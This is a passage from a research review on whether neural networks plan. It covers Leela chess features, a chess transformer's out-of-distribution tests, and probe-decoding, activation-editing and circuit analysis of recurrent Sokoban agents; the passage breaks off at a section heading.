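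Lin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a newer Leela network by breaking its computation into sparse features. For each position, they found the 100 features with the most influence on each of the two most likely moves, then divided the number of shared features by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined. The average was 7%, so the two moves shared only about 13 of their 100 features. It fell to 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move and rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. The low overlap suggests that Leela evaluates candidate moves largely separately, but they measured it only for first moves, not for the lines that follow. Some separation is also inevitable because the network computes each move's score from that move's start and end squares.

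One case study by Lin and colleagues favours pattern recognition. White can give checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. The network does represent the relevant facts, since weakening the features for the supporting bishop's control of h7, or making h7 look defended, makes the queen move much less likely. But a white pawn on g2 that has nothing to do with the mate also lowers the move's probability. When Lin and colleagues removed the feature that detects this pawn, the probability rose to 90.6%. A program that played out the queen move and examined the resulting position would recognise the mate without this change.

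Cruz found something similar when looking for positions with two different mates in two that both begin with a sacrifice. The Lichess database contained none, so Cruz composed some. Leela sometimes chose neither mate, even in fairly simple positions. In one position, L12H12 connected the right squares in both lines, but only weakly, and the connections became much stronger after Cruz changed the position to make other moves less attractive. These are only a few handmade examples, but they are unfamiliar positions with short wins, where general look-ahead ought to be most useful.

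### Positions that the network never trained on

The objection is ultimately about generalisation, which Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested directly in a different chess network. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, they trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to imitate Stockfish's choice of move in about 525 million positions. They first removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour, which can happen only after a pawn has been promoted.

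The network solved 58.8% of ordinary puzzles from start to finish, and 54.7% of puzzles with the excluded combinations of pieces, so its tactical ability carries over to combinations it was not trained on. This is less than p.b. asks for, because the researchers excluded combinations of pieces, not tactics. A back-rank mate, in which a rook or queen checks a king trapped at the edge of the board behind its own pawns, is the same pattern with or without a third queen elsewhere.

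The network did much worse on stranger boards. Mészáros and colleagues gave White two to four rooks and up to fifteen knights against a lone king. The network's moves were still legal 90.2% of the time but were among Stockfish's ten best in only 13.8% of positions. That measure is harsh when many moves win, but a program that searched would have had no special difficulty, since the rules are the same. In full games of Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, the network adapted somewhat but played worse than programs with explicit search. Nobody has looked for future moves inside this network, so its failures are only indirect evidence about Leela.

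### An experiment that could separate the two views

In the discussion below Jenner and colleagues' post, p.b. had proposed a better test. It involved training a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced checkmate, with one tactical motif removed from the checkmate examples but left in the examples of good moves. The network would then know how to play the combination without having learned that it leads to mate. If it relies on patterns, it should fail to predict the mate, but if it looks ahead, it can go through the moves it already knows and evaluate the final position.

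Jenner expected the network to predict the mate correctly anyway for a narrow motif, particularly if the two outputs shared most of their layers. He was less sure about a broad motif, such as all back-rank mates. Success with a single narrow motif would therefore do little to settle the question. The two also discussed retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. Jenner thought Leela would learn these faster than a new network, but mostly through something closer to pattern recognition, so that result would also be ambiguous.

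The test would be more informative if researchers trained several networks, removing a larger family of mates each time, from rook mates on one file to every mate along the edge of the board. If the networks rely on patterns, even patterns built from general parts, their predictions should get worse as the missing family grows. If they look ahead, accuracy should depend mainly on the length of the line and the number of plausible replies. The researchers could then patch the future landing squares in mates that each network had never seen labelled as mates. If those squares affected the checkmate prediction as strongly as they do for familiar mates, the network would be using its knowledge of the moves to work out a result it had not been given in training.

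## 2024 and 2025: probes that read a Sokoban agent's plan

In Sokoban, unlike chess, researchers can check a decoded plan against what the agent does next. Two studies did this with DRC agents, the recurrent networks that solve more levels when given thinking steps. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues released the first version of their study in 2024, and Bush and colleagues published theirs in 2025. Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on both, and Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues adapted the layout of their probes from Bush and colleagues. Each group trained its own DRC(3,3). Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained theirs for 2 billion steps, and it solved 99.3%.

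### Two labels for every square

To read a plan out of an agent, researchers first have to guess what form the plan takes. Bush and colleagues tested whether it was an ordered list of actions, such as left, left, up, right. They trained probes on a layer's whole memory to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only a little better than probes on the raw board, even though each had 10,240 parameters.

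The guess that worked ties each part of the plan to a place. Bush and colleagues defined two labels for every square:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each label is UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT or NEVER. Take a small board on which the agent starts at A2, next to a box at B2, and the target is at D1. The agent can push the box right twice, walk around below it and push it up. These are the labels at the start, with NEVER left blank:

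| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | | | | (target) |
| **2** | (agent) | (box) agent RIGHT, box RIGHT | agent RIGHT, box RIGHT | agent UP, box UP |
| **3** | | | agent DOWN | agent RIGHT |

Following the box's labels from its starting square gives its route: right to C2, right to D2, up to D1. The agent's labels give its route in the same way, including the detour through C3 and D3. Once the agent has stepped onto B2, both labels there change to NEVER, because neither the agent nor a box will pass through that square again.

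The agent label gives the direction in which the agent will enter a square, and the box label gives the direction in which a box will leave it. This fits the rules of the game, because the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto it, so the two labels match during a push. Bush and colleagues also tried the reverse, the direction in which the agent will leave a square and the direction in which a box will arrive. One-square probes did moderately worse on the agent's exit direction and slightly worse on the box's arrival direction.

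The labels leave out timing. They show only the next crossing of a square that the agent will cross twice, and they don't show which of four boxes it will push first. This probably explains why the probes for the action several steps ahead did poorly. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues therefore trained separate probes for the next box the agent will move and the next target it will fill.

### How well the probes read the labels

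The macro F1 scores below are worked out from the scores that Bush and colleagues give for each class.

| Label | Squares seen | Raw board | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 1 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Agent approach direction | 3×3 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Box push direction | 1 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Box push direction | 3×3 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

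Letting a probe see the neighbouring squares' activations too improves its score by only a few points, so the agent must store most of the information about a square at that square. Probes can decode both labels from all three layers, though the box labels are easier to decode than the agent's. When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from particular boxes to particular targets, often complete within the first few steps of a level. The decoded route for the agent itself contained more mistakes, mostly where it would walk without pushing a box. Bush and colleagues suspect that the agent works out the box routes first and then fits its own movements around them.

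Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained and tested their probes on a harder task, Boxoban's hard levels. They gave each probe 192 numbers per square from all three layers, and left out the first five steps of each level because the plan was still forming. Their scores also show that the boxes' routes are easier to read than the agent's. These scores are not directly comparable with those of Bush and colleagues, because Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues pooled the predictions for all classes before computing F1. Their agent probe also predicts the direction in which the agent will leave a square, which Bush and colleagues had found harder to read than the direction in which it enters.

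### How a plan changes from tick to tick

The probes can decode a plan after every tick, so researchers can watch the plan form. Bush and colleagues built levels by hand to make this easy to see, and they describe several patterns in the box routes.

Some routes grow forward from a box, gaining arrows over later ticks until they reach a target. Others grow backward from a target. In one level, the arrows nearest the lower-right target appeared first, and between the first and fifth ticks the route extended back to the lower-right box. Several routes can also grow during the same tick, whereas a conventional search program would have to extend them one at a time. Convolution makes this parallel growth easy because it applies the same operation to every square at once.

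The agent also drops routes that will not work. In one level, its plan after the first tick was a short route that took a box down through a corridor to the central target. That route was impossible because, with the box in the corridor, the agent could not have got behind it for the next push. The box would also have cut the agent off from another box and its target. Over the next few ticks, the arrows through the corridor disappeared and a longer route formed around it. In another level, the plan sent two boxes to the same target for the first three ticks. One of them could not reach any other target, and during the fourth and fifth ticks the agent rerouted the other box.

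Bush and colleagues give five examples of each pattern. Because they designed the levels to make the patterns visible, the examples cannot show how common the patterns are in ordinary play. But in these examples the agent corrects its routes before acting on them, which is hard to explain if the arrows only predict its habitual moves.

The agent also plans in situations that never occurred in training. It forms routes on boards with five or six boxes, and even on boards from which the researchers have removed the agent itself, though on some of those boards it later loses the plan. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the agent rerouted around it in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan switched to that route in three examples and did not change in the other two. They suggest that the agent may mark some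 routes as complete and stop working on them.

Bush and colleagues measured the improvement over many levels by making the agent take five thinking steps at the start of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. They decoded the plan after each tick and compared it with what the agent went on to do. The macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both labels and in every layer. Part of the early rise may come from the probes, because Bush and colleagues trained them only on activations from the last tick of each step. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues saw the same improvement in their agent, and also saw the decoded box routes grow longer.

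Another experiment tested whether the agent needs more ticks when it has more distance to cover. Bush and colleagues made levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, another target in the corridor's entrance and a second box next to the entrance. Pushing the second box onto the nearby target was the tempting first move, but it permanently blocked the corridor. They varied the corridor's length and counted how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels. It needed none when the corridor was two squares long, two when it was ten squares long and three when it was fourteen. The decoded plans explain the difference, because the agent's route grew backward from the far end of the corridor and the plan for the nearby box changed when the route reached the entrance.

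The corridor result is consistent with a search that works backward from distant boxes, but also with a simpler process that spreads information one square at a time. Dead-end filling, which the maze solver seems to have learned, also takes longer in longer corridors. The decoded routes are better evidence of planning than the timing, because they show the agent's later path spreading along the corridor.

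### Making the agent take the longer way

To change the plan, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights w for the desired class to the activations g at a square:

new g = g + w

They tested this on two sets of 200 levels, each made from 25 handmade levels in eight orientations. Every level had a short solution and a longer one. The agent could choose between two paths to the boxes in the first set, and between two routes for pushing one box to its target in the second. Without intervention, the agent chose the short option.

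In each edit, the researchers added the weights for NEVER to the squares along the short route, and repeated this on every step. They also added the weights for a direction to the first square of the long route until the agent had made that move. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. As a control, they used random probes.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
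|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did much better in every layer, but random vectors worked surprisingly often. For edits to the agent's route, the success rates of five random probes had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some must have worked most of the time. A likely reason is that these levels offer only two paths, so any vector that steers the agent away from the short one will send it along the other. The clearest result is for the box edits in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked.

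When Bush and colleagues left out the part of the edit that discouraged the short route, success fell much further for the agent's route than for the box's. They suggest that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding certain squares.

These edits all made the agent play worse. Bush and colleagues also tried to improve its play on another 200 levels, which had the trap at the corridor entrance. The agent solved none of these levels without thinking steps and most of them with enough thinking steps. The researchers replaced the thinking steps with an edit that marked the corridor entrance as a square the agent would step onto, as if it had already extended its route back that far. This worked very well in the second layer, and the agent pushed the nearby box out of the way. Editing that box's push direction worked in the third layer, but in the second it worked no better than using random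 vectors. Bush and colleagues infer that the agent detects conflicts between its routes in or just after the second layer. Whatever the mechanism, marking one square had much the same effect as several thinking steps, which is strong evidence that the agent uses the routes in its calculations.

### Edits on hard levels

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues objected that handmade levels are too easy a test, and that adding w is imprecise. With activations h and weights p, a class's score is h·p, and adding p raises it by p·p, whatever it was before. That may be too little in one position and too much in another. They instead raised the score to a chosen level α:

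new h = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / (p·p)

This is the smallest change to h that brings the score up to α. Suppose p·p is 10 and the current score for UP is 5. Adding p raises the score to 15, but NEVER could still win if its score was 20. With α set to 30, the formula adds 2.5 times p, which raises the score to 5 + 2.5 × 10 = 30. If the score was already above 30, the formula changes nothing. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues also set the scores of the other four classes to zero. They report that they needed this method to see any effect on the hard levels.

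They also used a different test, in which they took about 8,000 positions from hard levels, tried to divert the agent or a box in each of the three alternative directions, and checked whether the next action changed as intended. Each of these roughly 24,000 attempts is counted separately in the average column, while a position is a success in the best-case column if any of its three attempts worked.

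| Probe | F1 | Average success | Best-case success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent directions | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The researchers introduced the best-case measure because the agent often refused to push a box where it would obviously get stuck, such as against a wall when its target was elsewhere, and they did not want to count these refusals as failures. This explanation is reasonable, but the higher numbers do little to support it, because three independent attempts at the average rates would succeed at least once in 87%, 20%, 16% and 13% of positions, which is very close to the best-case column. The average is therefore more informative. A success rate of 49% is still high for an edit at one square of a difficult level, where the rest of the agent's memory still holds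 the old plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues suspect that the conflict between the old and imposed plans caused some of the failures. When they stopped editing, the agent usually dropped the imposed plan and worked out a better one.

Bush and colleagues had more success editing the agent's route, while Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues had more success editing the boxes' routes. The difference probably comes from the tests. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent was walking freely when it had to choose between paths, whereas in the other study's hard levels it was often pushing a box. Bush and colleagues also discouraged the short path on every step, which was the part of the edit that mattered most for the agent's route.

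### Walking in circles to gain time

A DRC agent computes only when it acts. If its plan is not ready, it can either make a move that may turn out to be bad or waste a move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues noticed that their agent often wasted moves by walking in a loop back to where it started without touching a box. They called this pacing and counted 13,702 such cycles on the medium levels. The agent loses 0.1 points for every step, so training should have removed pacing unless it helped.

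Most cycles began within the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least complete. The researchers paired each step in a cycle with a step at the same point of another episode where the agent was not pacing. On hard levels, the F1 score of the decoded box plan was 51% at the start of a cycle, against 68% at the paired steps. It then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. The decoded plan also grew faster during cycles, by 2.03 squares per step against 1.37. These differences are consistent with the agent pacing when its plan is poor, but they are not conclusive, since a poor plan has more room to improve whatever the agent does.

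More direct evidence came from giving the agent extra thinking steps. Six of them at the start of a level removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps. In another test, when the agent was about to begin a cycle, the researchers made it take the same number of thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of cases, the agent then followed the same path it had originally taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps, so the cycle had served only to pass the time. The median solution to an ordinary training level is 30 steps long.

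Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues also trained new agents that could stand still, at a penalty between 0.05 and 0.1 points. The smaller this penalty, the more often the agents stood still instead of walking in circles. The total number of steps spent on either stayed about the same. This pattern would be very odd if most cycles were accidental, though some may be.

Nothing suggests the agent keeps track of its pacing. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle had an F1 of only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes. The agent may simply have learned to avoid touching boxes while its routes are incomplete.

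Extra time does not help on every level. With six thinking steps, the agent newly solved 6.9% of the medium levels but failed 2.2% that it had solved before. It solved another 19.0% with a higher score than before and 5.3% with a lower one. On one level where thinking helped, the agent without extra time pushed its boxes in an order that left no room to get one of them to its target. With time to think, it started with a different box. On another level, the agent took a needless detour after thinking but still solved the level.

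### When the plans appear in training

If thinking steps help by improving the plan, an agent should start to benefit from them around the time in training when it begins to represent plans. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent after every million steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved with five thinking steps than without. Better probe scores correlated strongly with larger gains from thinking steps.

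Almost everything about an agent improves early in training, so two abilities can rise together without being connected. Bush and colleagues therefore measured how much each copy's plan improved, by F1 score, between the first and fifteenth ticks of thinking time. Copies whose plans improved more also tended to solve more extra levels. This is still a correlation, but it covers the same few ticks in which the benefit of thinking time must arise. It is also consistent with the edits in the corridor levels, which produced a similar benefit without the extra ticks.

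### Boards larger than any in training

The DRC agent's convolutional layers can process a board of any size, but the small network that turns their output into a move works only for 10×10 boards. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues replaced that small network with probes that read the agent's next action from each square of the third layer, and a simple formula that combined the probes' outputs across the board into a single move. They fitted the formula to match the original network's moves on 3,000 levels. On new medium-difficulty levels, it matched the original network's move 77.9% of the time.

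The modified agent solved 64 of 484 puzzles from human-made collections that were larger than 10×10 in both directions, 38 of 203 that were larger in one direction, and 221 of 486 that were within the original size. The largest solved puzzles had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels, and one needed 128 thinking steps. The 13% success rate on puzzles larger in both directions is modest, but their designers made them difficult, and replacing the output network had already reduced accuracy somewhat. The successes show that the recurrent layers do most of the planning without relying on anything the output network learned about 10×10 boards.

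The researchers also tested the agent's limits on levels where it had to push boxes through a long zigzag of corridors. It solved levels up to 15×15 squares but failed at 16×16 and above, however long it had to think. In the larger levels it pushed boxes through some of the corridors but never found the complete path. Its method can therefore extend routes only up to a certain length in practice.

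### Other networks and another game

The DRC agent's design suits Sokoban unusually well, so both groups checked whether simpler networks plan too. Bush and colleagues found the same labels in a DRC(1,9), with one layer and nine ticks, and in a DRC(9,1), with nine layers and one tick. The DRC(9,1) represented the box routes most clearly in layers 6 to 8 and its own route in layers 8 and 9. Edits to the box routes worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8. An accurate probe may therefore be reading a finished plan when changing it no longer has much effect.

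A ResNet has no memory, so it has to work out its plan again on every step. In Bush and colleagues' 24-block ResNet, the probes for box routes improved up to about layer 10 and those for the agent's route up to about layer 16, after which both declined. The network seems to refine its plan over layers as the DRC agent does over ticks, and the decoded routes changed in similar ways. In one level, the first layer's plan sent two boxes to the same target, and a later layer's plan sent one of them elsewhere. Edits with the probes' weights worked best in the first layer, before most of this revision.

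Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues got similar results with a smaller ResNet. A probe on all of its layers together predicted box directions with an F1 of 84.5%, close to the DRC agent's score. The plan improved over the first four layers but not from one step of the game to the next, as expected for a network without memory. The ResNet still solved fewer medium and hard levels than the DRC agent.

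Mini PacMan was a harder test of the method. The agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, and special pills briefly let it eat the ghosts. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on 13×13 mazes and first probed for the same agent label as in Sokoban, but found little sign of it. A label limited to the next 16 steps worked better, particularly when it recorded only which squares the agent would visit, not the direction. The decoded paths often led to a pill or an edible ghost, and large parts of them changed during the game. In slides for a conference talk, Bush and colleagues describe this as forward planning with a changing horizon.

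Bush and colleagues acknowledge that this result is preliminary. They had to try several labels before one worked, and they think even that one only correlates with what the agent really represents. It makes sense that a plan for the rest of the episode would be less useful in a game with moving enemies. Researchers who look for the wrong kind of plan may therefore wrongly conclude that an agent has none. Outside grid games, *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* reports planning-like behaviour in model-free recurrent agents that forage among predators in a large open world.

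### Whether the agent searches

Both groups agree that the agent represents a plan, improves it with more computation and acts on it, but they disagree about search. Bush and colleagues describe the process as parallel bidirectional search. Bidirectional search is a standard technique in which a program works forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two paths meet. It suits Sokoban because boxes and targets are obvious places to begin, and two short paths take less computation to find than one long one.

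Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. They had seen plans change. In one level, the decoded route for the fourth box first went down and right, and the agent later moved the box another way. But they had not seen two rival plans at the same time, or any mechanism that compared them. They also looked for the values such a comparison would need. A probe on a whole layer explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in the agent's estimate of its future reward, and a probe that saw only the average of each channel over the board did nearly as well. The researchers think both probes were in effect counting the squares on the agent's planned route, since the agent loses points with every step. Probes on single squares explained 41% to 79% of the variation, but their outputs showed no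 pattern that looked like separate values for separate plans.

Neither side's evidence was strong on this point. Bush and colleagues' examples of parallel planning mostly show routes for different boxes, which are parts of one plan rather than alternatives. When the agent dropped a blocked route, it may have been repairing its only plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues looked for values in only one form, but an agent could compare routes without storing a separate estimate of future reward for each.

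The agent's rare blunders suggest that its evaluation of plans is limited. In one level, two boxes on the right each had an easy path to the same target. The agent pushed one box onto the target, pushed it off to make room for the other, and repeated this indefinitely. A program that compared complete plans would have detected that this one could never finish.

The same research group has since moved towards Bush and colleagues' view. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues studied a level with two equally good routes for a single box and found that both routes were active in the agent's memory at first. Within a few steps, the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. They found these rival plans by reading individual channels directly. The group's earlier study had looked for them with probes, which also put weight on channels that only happened to correlate with future moves. The group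 now describes the process as bidirectional search and compares the strength of a route's activations to a value, though an unusual one because it does not depend on the route's length.

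## 2025 and 2026: how the Sokoban network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues changed their minds about search after tracing how the DRC agent's weights produce its plan. In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), they examined every channel of their DRC(3,3) by hand and then worked out how the channels feed one another. They presented a revised version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Probes had shown that the activations contain a plan, but not how the network produces it. The weights are the same for every level, so an account of what they do should also hold for untested levels.

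### Channels that hold the plan

The network's three layers output 32 channels each, or 96 in all. The researchers watched each channel while the agent played, guessed what it stood for and sorted the channels into seven groups:

| Group | What the channel marks | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which the agent will push a box in one particular direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction | 10 |
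| Combined path | Future moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action, local | The agent's next move, at the agent's own square | 4 |
| Next action, pooled | The agent's next move, across the whole board | 4 |
| Entity | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Unclear | 21 |

The first three groups together contain the 59 path channels. An observer can follow a box's route square by square in the box-movement channels without a trained probe, though some channels mark the plan with negative values and many are offset from the board by about a square. The researchers estimated each channel's offset and corrected for it.

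One check on the labels used linear regression to predict each channel's activations. When the regression used only the current board, its predictions for the box-movement channels had an average correlation of 21% with the real activations. Adding the future moves of the boxes and the agent raised this to 66%. For the entity channels, which mark where things are now, the correlation rose only from 71% to 77%, as expected.

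### Two boxes crossing one square

One set of arrows cannot describe a square that two boxes will cross in different directions, and the labels used for the earlier probes recorded only the next crossing. The network represents both crossings by using short-term and long-term channels for the same direction. Seven of the 20 box-movement channels are long-term.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues measured how well each channel predicts moves different numbers of steps ahead. They used AUC, the chance that a channel is more active at a randomly chosen square where the move will happen than at one where it won't. The short-term channels have an AUC above 95% for box moves in the next 10 steps. The long-term channels predict later moves better, and together the two kinds predict moves up to 50 steps ahead with an AUC above 95%.

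When one box will cross a square going right and another will cross it later going down, the long-term "down" channel marks the square well in advance and continuously signals the short-term "down" channel. But the short-term "right" channel is also active there, and it suppresses the short-term "down" channel through negative weights. After the first box has crossed, the agent receives a new image of the board. The weights that process this image respond to a box or the agent with the opposite sign to the plan, which erases the completed move. The short-term "right" channel then becomes inactive, allowing the short-term "down" channel to activate.

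The plan lasts from one step to the next mainly because each layer's output, h, goes back in as an input. It does not depend much on the stored memory, c, even though that is the part of an LSTM designed for memory. The agent solved 21% fewer levels when c was replaced with its average value at the start of every step, and none when h was replaced in the same way.

### How the weights write a route

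The process begins with the encoder. It has no non-linear functions, so the researchers could multiply its weights by those of the recurrent layers to get a single 9×9 filter from the picture of the level to each gate. Many of these filters respond to a target or the agent several squares away in a particular direction. They start short pieces of route at the boxes, the targets and the agent.

The extension kernels then lengthen the pieces. A kernel is the small patch of weights that a convolution applies around every square. A box pushed right moves one square, and the agent may be able to push it right again from there, so one kernel copies activation in a box-right channel one square to the right. This extends the route forward from the box. Another kernel copies the activation one square to the left, extending the route backward from the target. Other kernels handle turns by passing activation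 from one direction's channel to another's. The weights for continuing straight are much larger than those for turning, so a route tends to run straight until something stops it.

These kernels contain information about where each move leads, which is part of what a transition model provides in a conventional planning program, even though the agent was trained with a model-free method.

When a route hits a wall, the network removes the blocked part by writing a negative value at the wall and spreading it back along the route. The output gate in this version of the DRC ranges from −1 to 1, so it can make an activation negative by reversing its sign. The kernels that extend routes also carry these negative values. The backward kernel carries them back towards the box if the route was built forward from a box, and the forward kernel carries them towards the target if the route was built backward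 from a target.

The last mechanism settles conflicts between directions. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other and reinforce themselves, so a small lead grows until only one direction remains. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call this winner-takes-all. The long-term channels are not part of this competition, so plans for later moves can survive.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these parts work together. Squares A, B, C and D lie in a row, with a box on A and the target on D. The box needs three pushes to the right, from A, B and C. The table gives the value of a box-right channel at those three squares. The encoder starts with a 3 at A, the box's end, and a 3 at C, the target's end. On each tick, a square's new value is its old value plus the old values of its neighbours in the row, limited to between −9 and 9. The target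 square, D, contributes nothing.

| Tick | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The two pieces meet at B on the first tick and strengthen each other on the second. Now put a wall on D and the target somewhere else. The wall has a constant value of −9, and only the box starts a route in this row:

| Tick | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 0 | 0 |
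| 1 | 3 | 3 | −9 |
| 2 | 6 | −3 | −9 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | −9 |
| 4 | −3 | −9 | −9 |

On the first tick, the route grows from A to B while the wall makes C negative. The negative value reaches B on the second tick and A on the fourth. Suppose a longer route to the target also starts with a push down from A and feeds a constant value of 2 into the box-down channel there. "Right" is stronger at A and suppresses "down" until the fourth tick, when "right" falls to −3, "down" becomes stronger and the plan changes. The real network has many kernels of each kind, spread over three layers and several gates, and its values are not whole numbers.

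### Pruning and selection in real levels

The researchers observed the pruning in a 20×20 level designed for the purpose. The route grew backward from the target to a junction, where it could turn or go straight. It went straight because the weights for that direction are larger, then turned at one wall and ran into another. By the sixth step of the level, the box-right channel had a strong negative value at the second wall. The negative value spread back along the route and weakened the choice to go straight at the junction. Four steps later, the plan followed the correct path. When the researchers forced the value at the wall to be positive, the pruning did not happen, and the planned route went through the wall.

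The researchers tested the winner-takes-all mechanism in the level with two equally good routes for one box. Normally the route that starts down suppresses the one that starts right, because the kernels reinforce "down" slightly more than "right". When the researchers set the weights between the two directions' channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

The network derives the agent's route from the boxes' routes, as Bush and colleagues had suspected. To push a box down, the agent has to stand one square above it, and the kernel from a box-down channel to an agent-down channel shifts the activation up by one square. The agent-movement channels then extend these pieces of the route with their own kernels, connecting the agent to the boxes it has to push. The four local next-action channels then pick out the move at the agent's square, and the four pooled ones spread it over the board for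 the output layers to use.

### Removing and editing the stored plan

If the plan is in the path channels, the agent should play badly without the information stored there. To remove that information, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues ran the network on the previous observation with a blank memory and copied the resulting activations into a chosen group of channels. Those channels could still respond to the board, but had lost what they had built up over earlier steps.

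This reduced the number of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6% for the 59 path channels and by 10.5% for the other 37. For a random 37 of the path channels, the reduction was 41.3%, so group size explains little of the difference. These reductions are relative, so an agent that normally solves 76.6% of such levels would solve about 32%, 69% and 45% of them, respectively. The agent can therefore solve a fair number of medium levels while planning almost from scratch on every step. This fits Guez and colleagues' earlier finding that a DRC still solved most ordinary levels when they wiped its memory at every step.

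The researchers also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. They tried this on 10,000 steps of play and counted an edit as successful if it produced any of the alternatives:

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Local next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
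| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Activations, using the earlier box probe | 82.5% |
| Activations, using the earlier agent probe | 20.7% |

The near-perfect scores for the next-action channels confirm that the network's decision passes through them. Those channels hold only one move, so the score for the box-movement channels is the important one for planning. It shows that the labels are correct about direction, because the researchers chose each edit using only the labels.

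### Levels far beyond the training size

The DRC agent fails on large levels even with plenty of time to think, because the channel activations that represent a route weaken as the route gets longer and disappear after about 10 to 15 squares. If that is the only cause, slightly larger weights should fix the problem.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues multiplied the kernels that carry activations between and within the recurrent layers by 1.2, without retraining. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 25×25 squares, where it had failed at 16×16, and solved a 40×40 version of the level with the dead end. The main text gives the factor for the 40×40 level as 1.4, but the more detailed appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4, so 1.2 is probably right. Larger factors make the plan brittle, because wrong routes become too strong for the walls to erase. On much larger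 levels, the routes fade even when strengthened.

This is good evidence that fading activations limit the agent's planning, but weaker evidence about the extension kernels in particular, since many other weights were multiplied too. Scaling only the path channels' kernels did not work as well.

A reader of *Pacing outside the box: RNNs learn to plan in Sokoban*, a 2024 post by researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, asked whether lengthening a hallway, which adds steps but no decisions, would interfere with the agent's planning, or whether the agent could skip over the uneventful part. The mechanism suggests that the agent can't skip it, because the kernels extend a route through a hallway a few squares per tick, as they do anywhere else. A longer hallway should therefore take more ticks and eventually exceed the range. This is consistent with Bush and colleagues' corridor levels,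 where the agent needed more thinking steps for longer corridors.

### Other training runs

Networks can reach the same performance in different ways, so the researchers looked at four more DRC(3,3) agents trained from different random starting weights. They replaced the manual labelling with an automatic method that labelled a channel if that channel predicted the corresponding moves with an AUC above 0.95. On the original network, this method found the box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7% against the manual labels.

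Each of the four networks had 21 to 28 box-movement channels and 6 to 8 agent-movement channels, by the automatic count. All had both short-term and long-term channels, although one had only two long-term channels. All had kernels that extend routes forward and backward, and most had the winner-takes-all pattern. The similarity is impressive for networks that trained independently, but the evidence for it is only structural, because the researchers did not repeat the ablations and edits on these networks.

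They also followed the winner-takes-all weights through the training of the original network, using the measure

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

where self is the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves and cross is the average weight to other directions. The measure was close to −1 for the first 10 million steps and reached +1 at about 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. This looks like a sudden change, but the formula exaggerates it. It equals +1 whenever self is positive and cross is negative, however small they are. The weights themselves kept growing long afterwards, to about 0.5 and −0.2. Most of the benefit from thinking steps had appeared by 70 million steps, so the mechanism was in place at about the time when extra computation began to help.

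### Do probes pick up the wrong channels?

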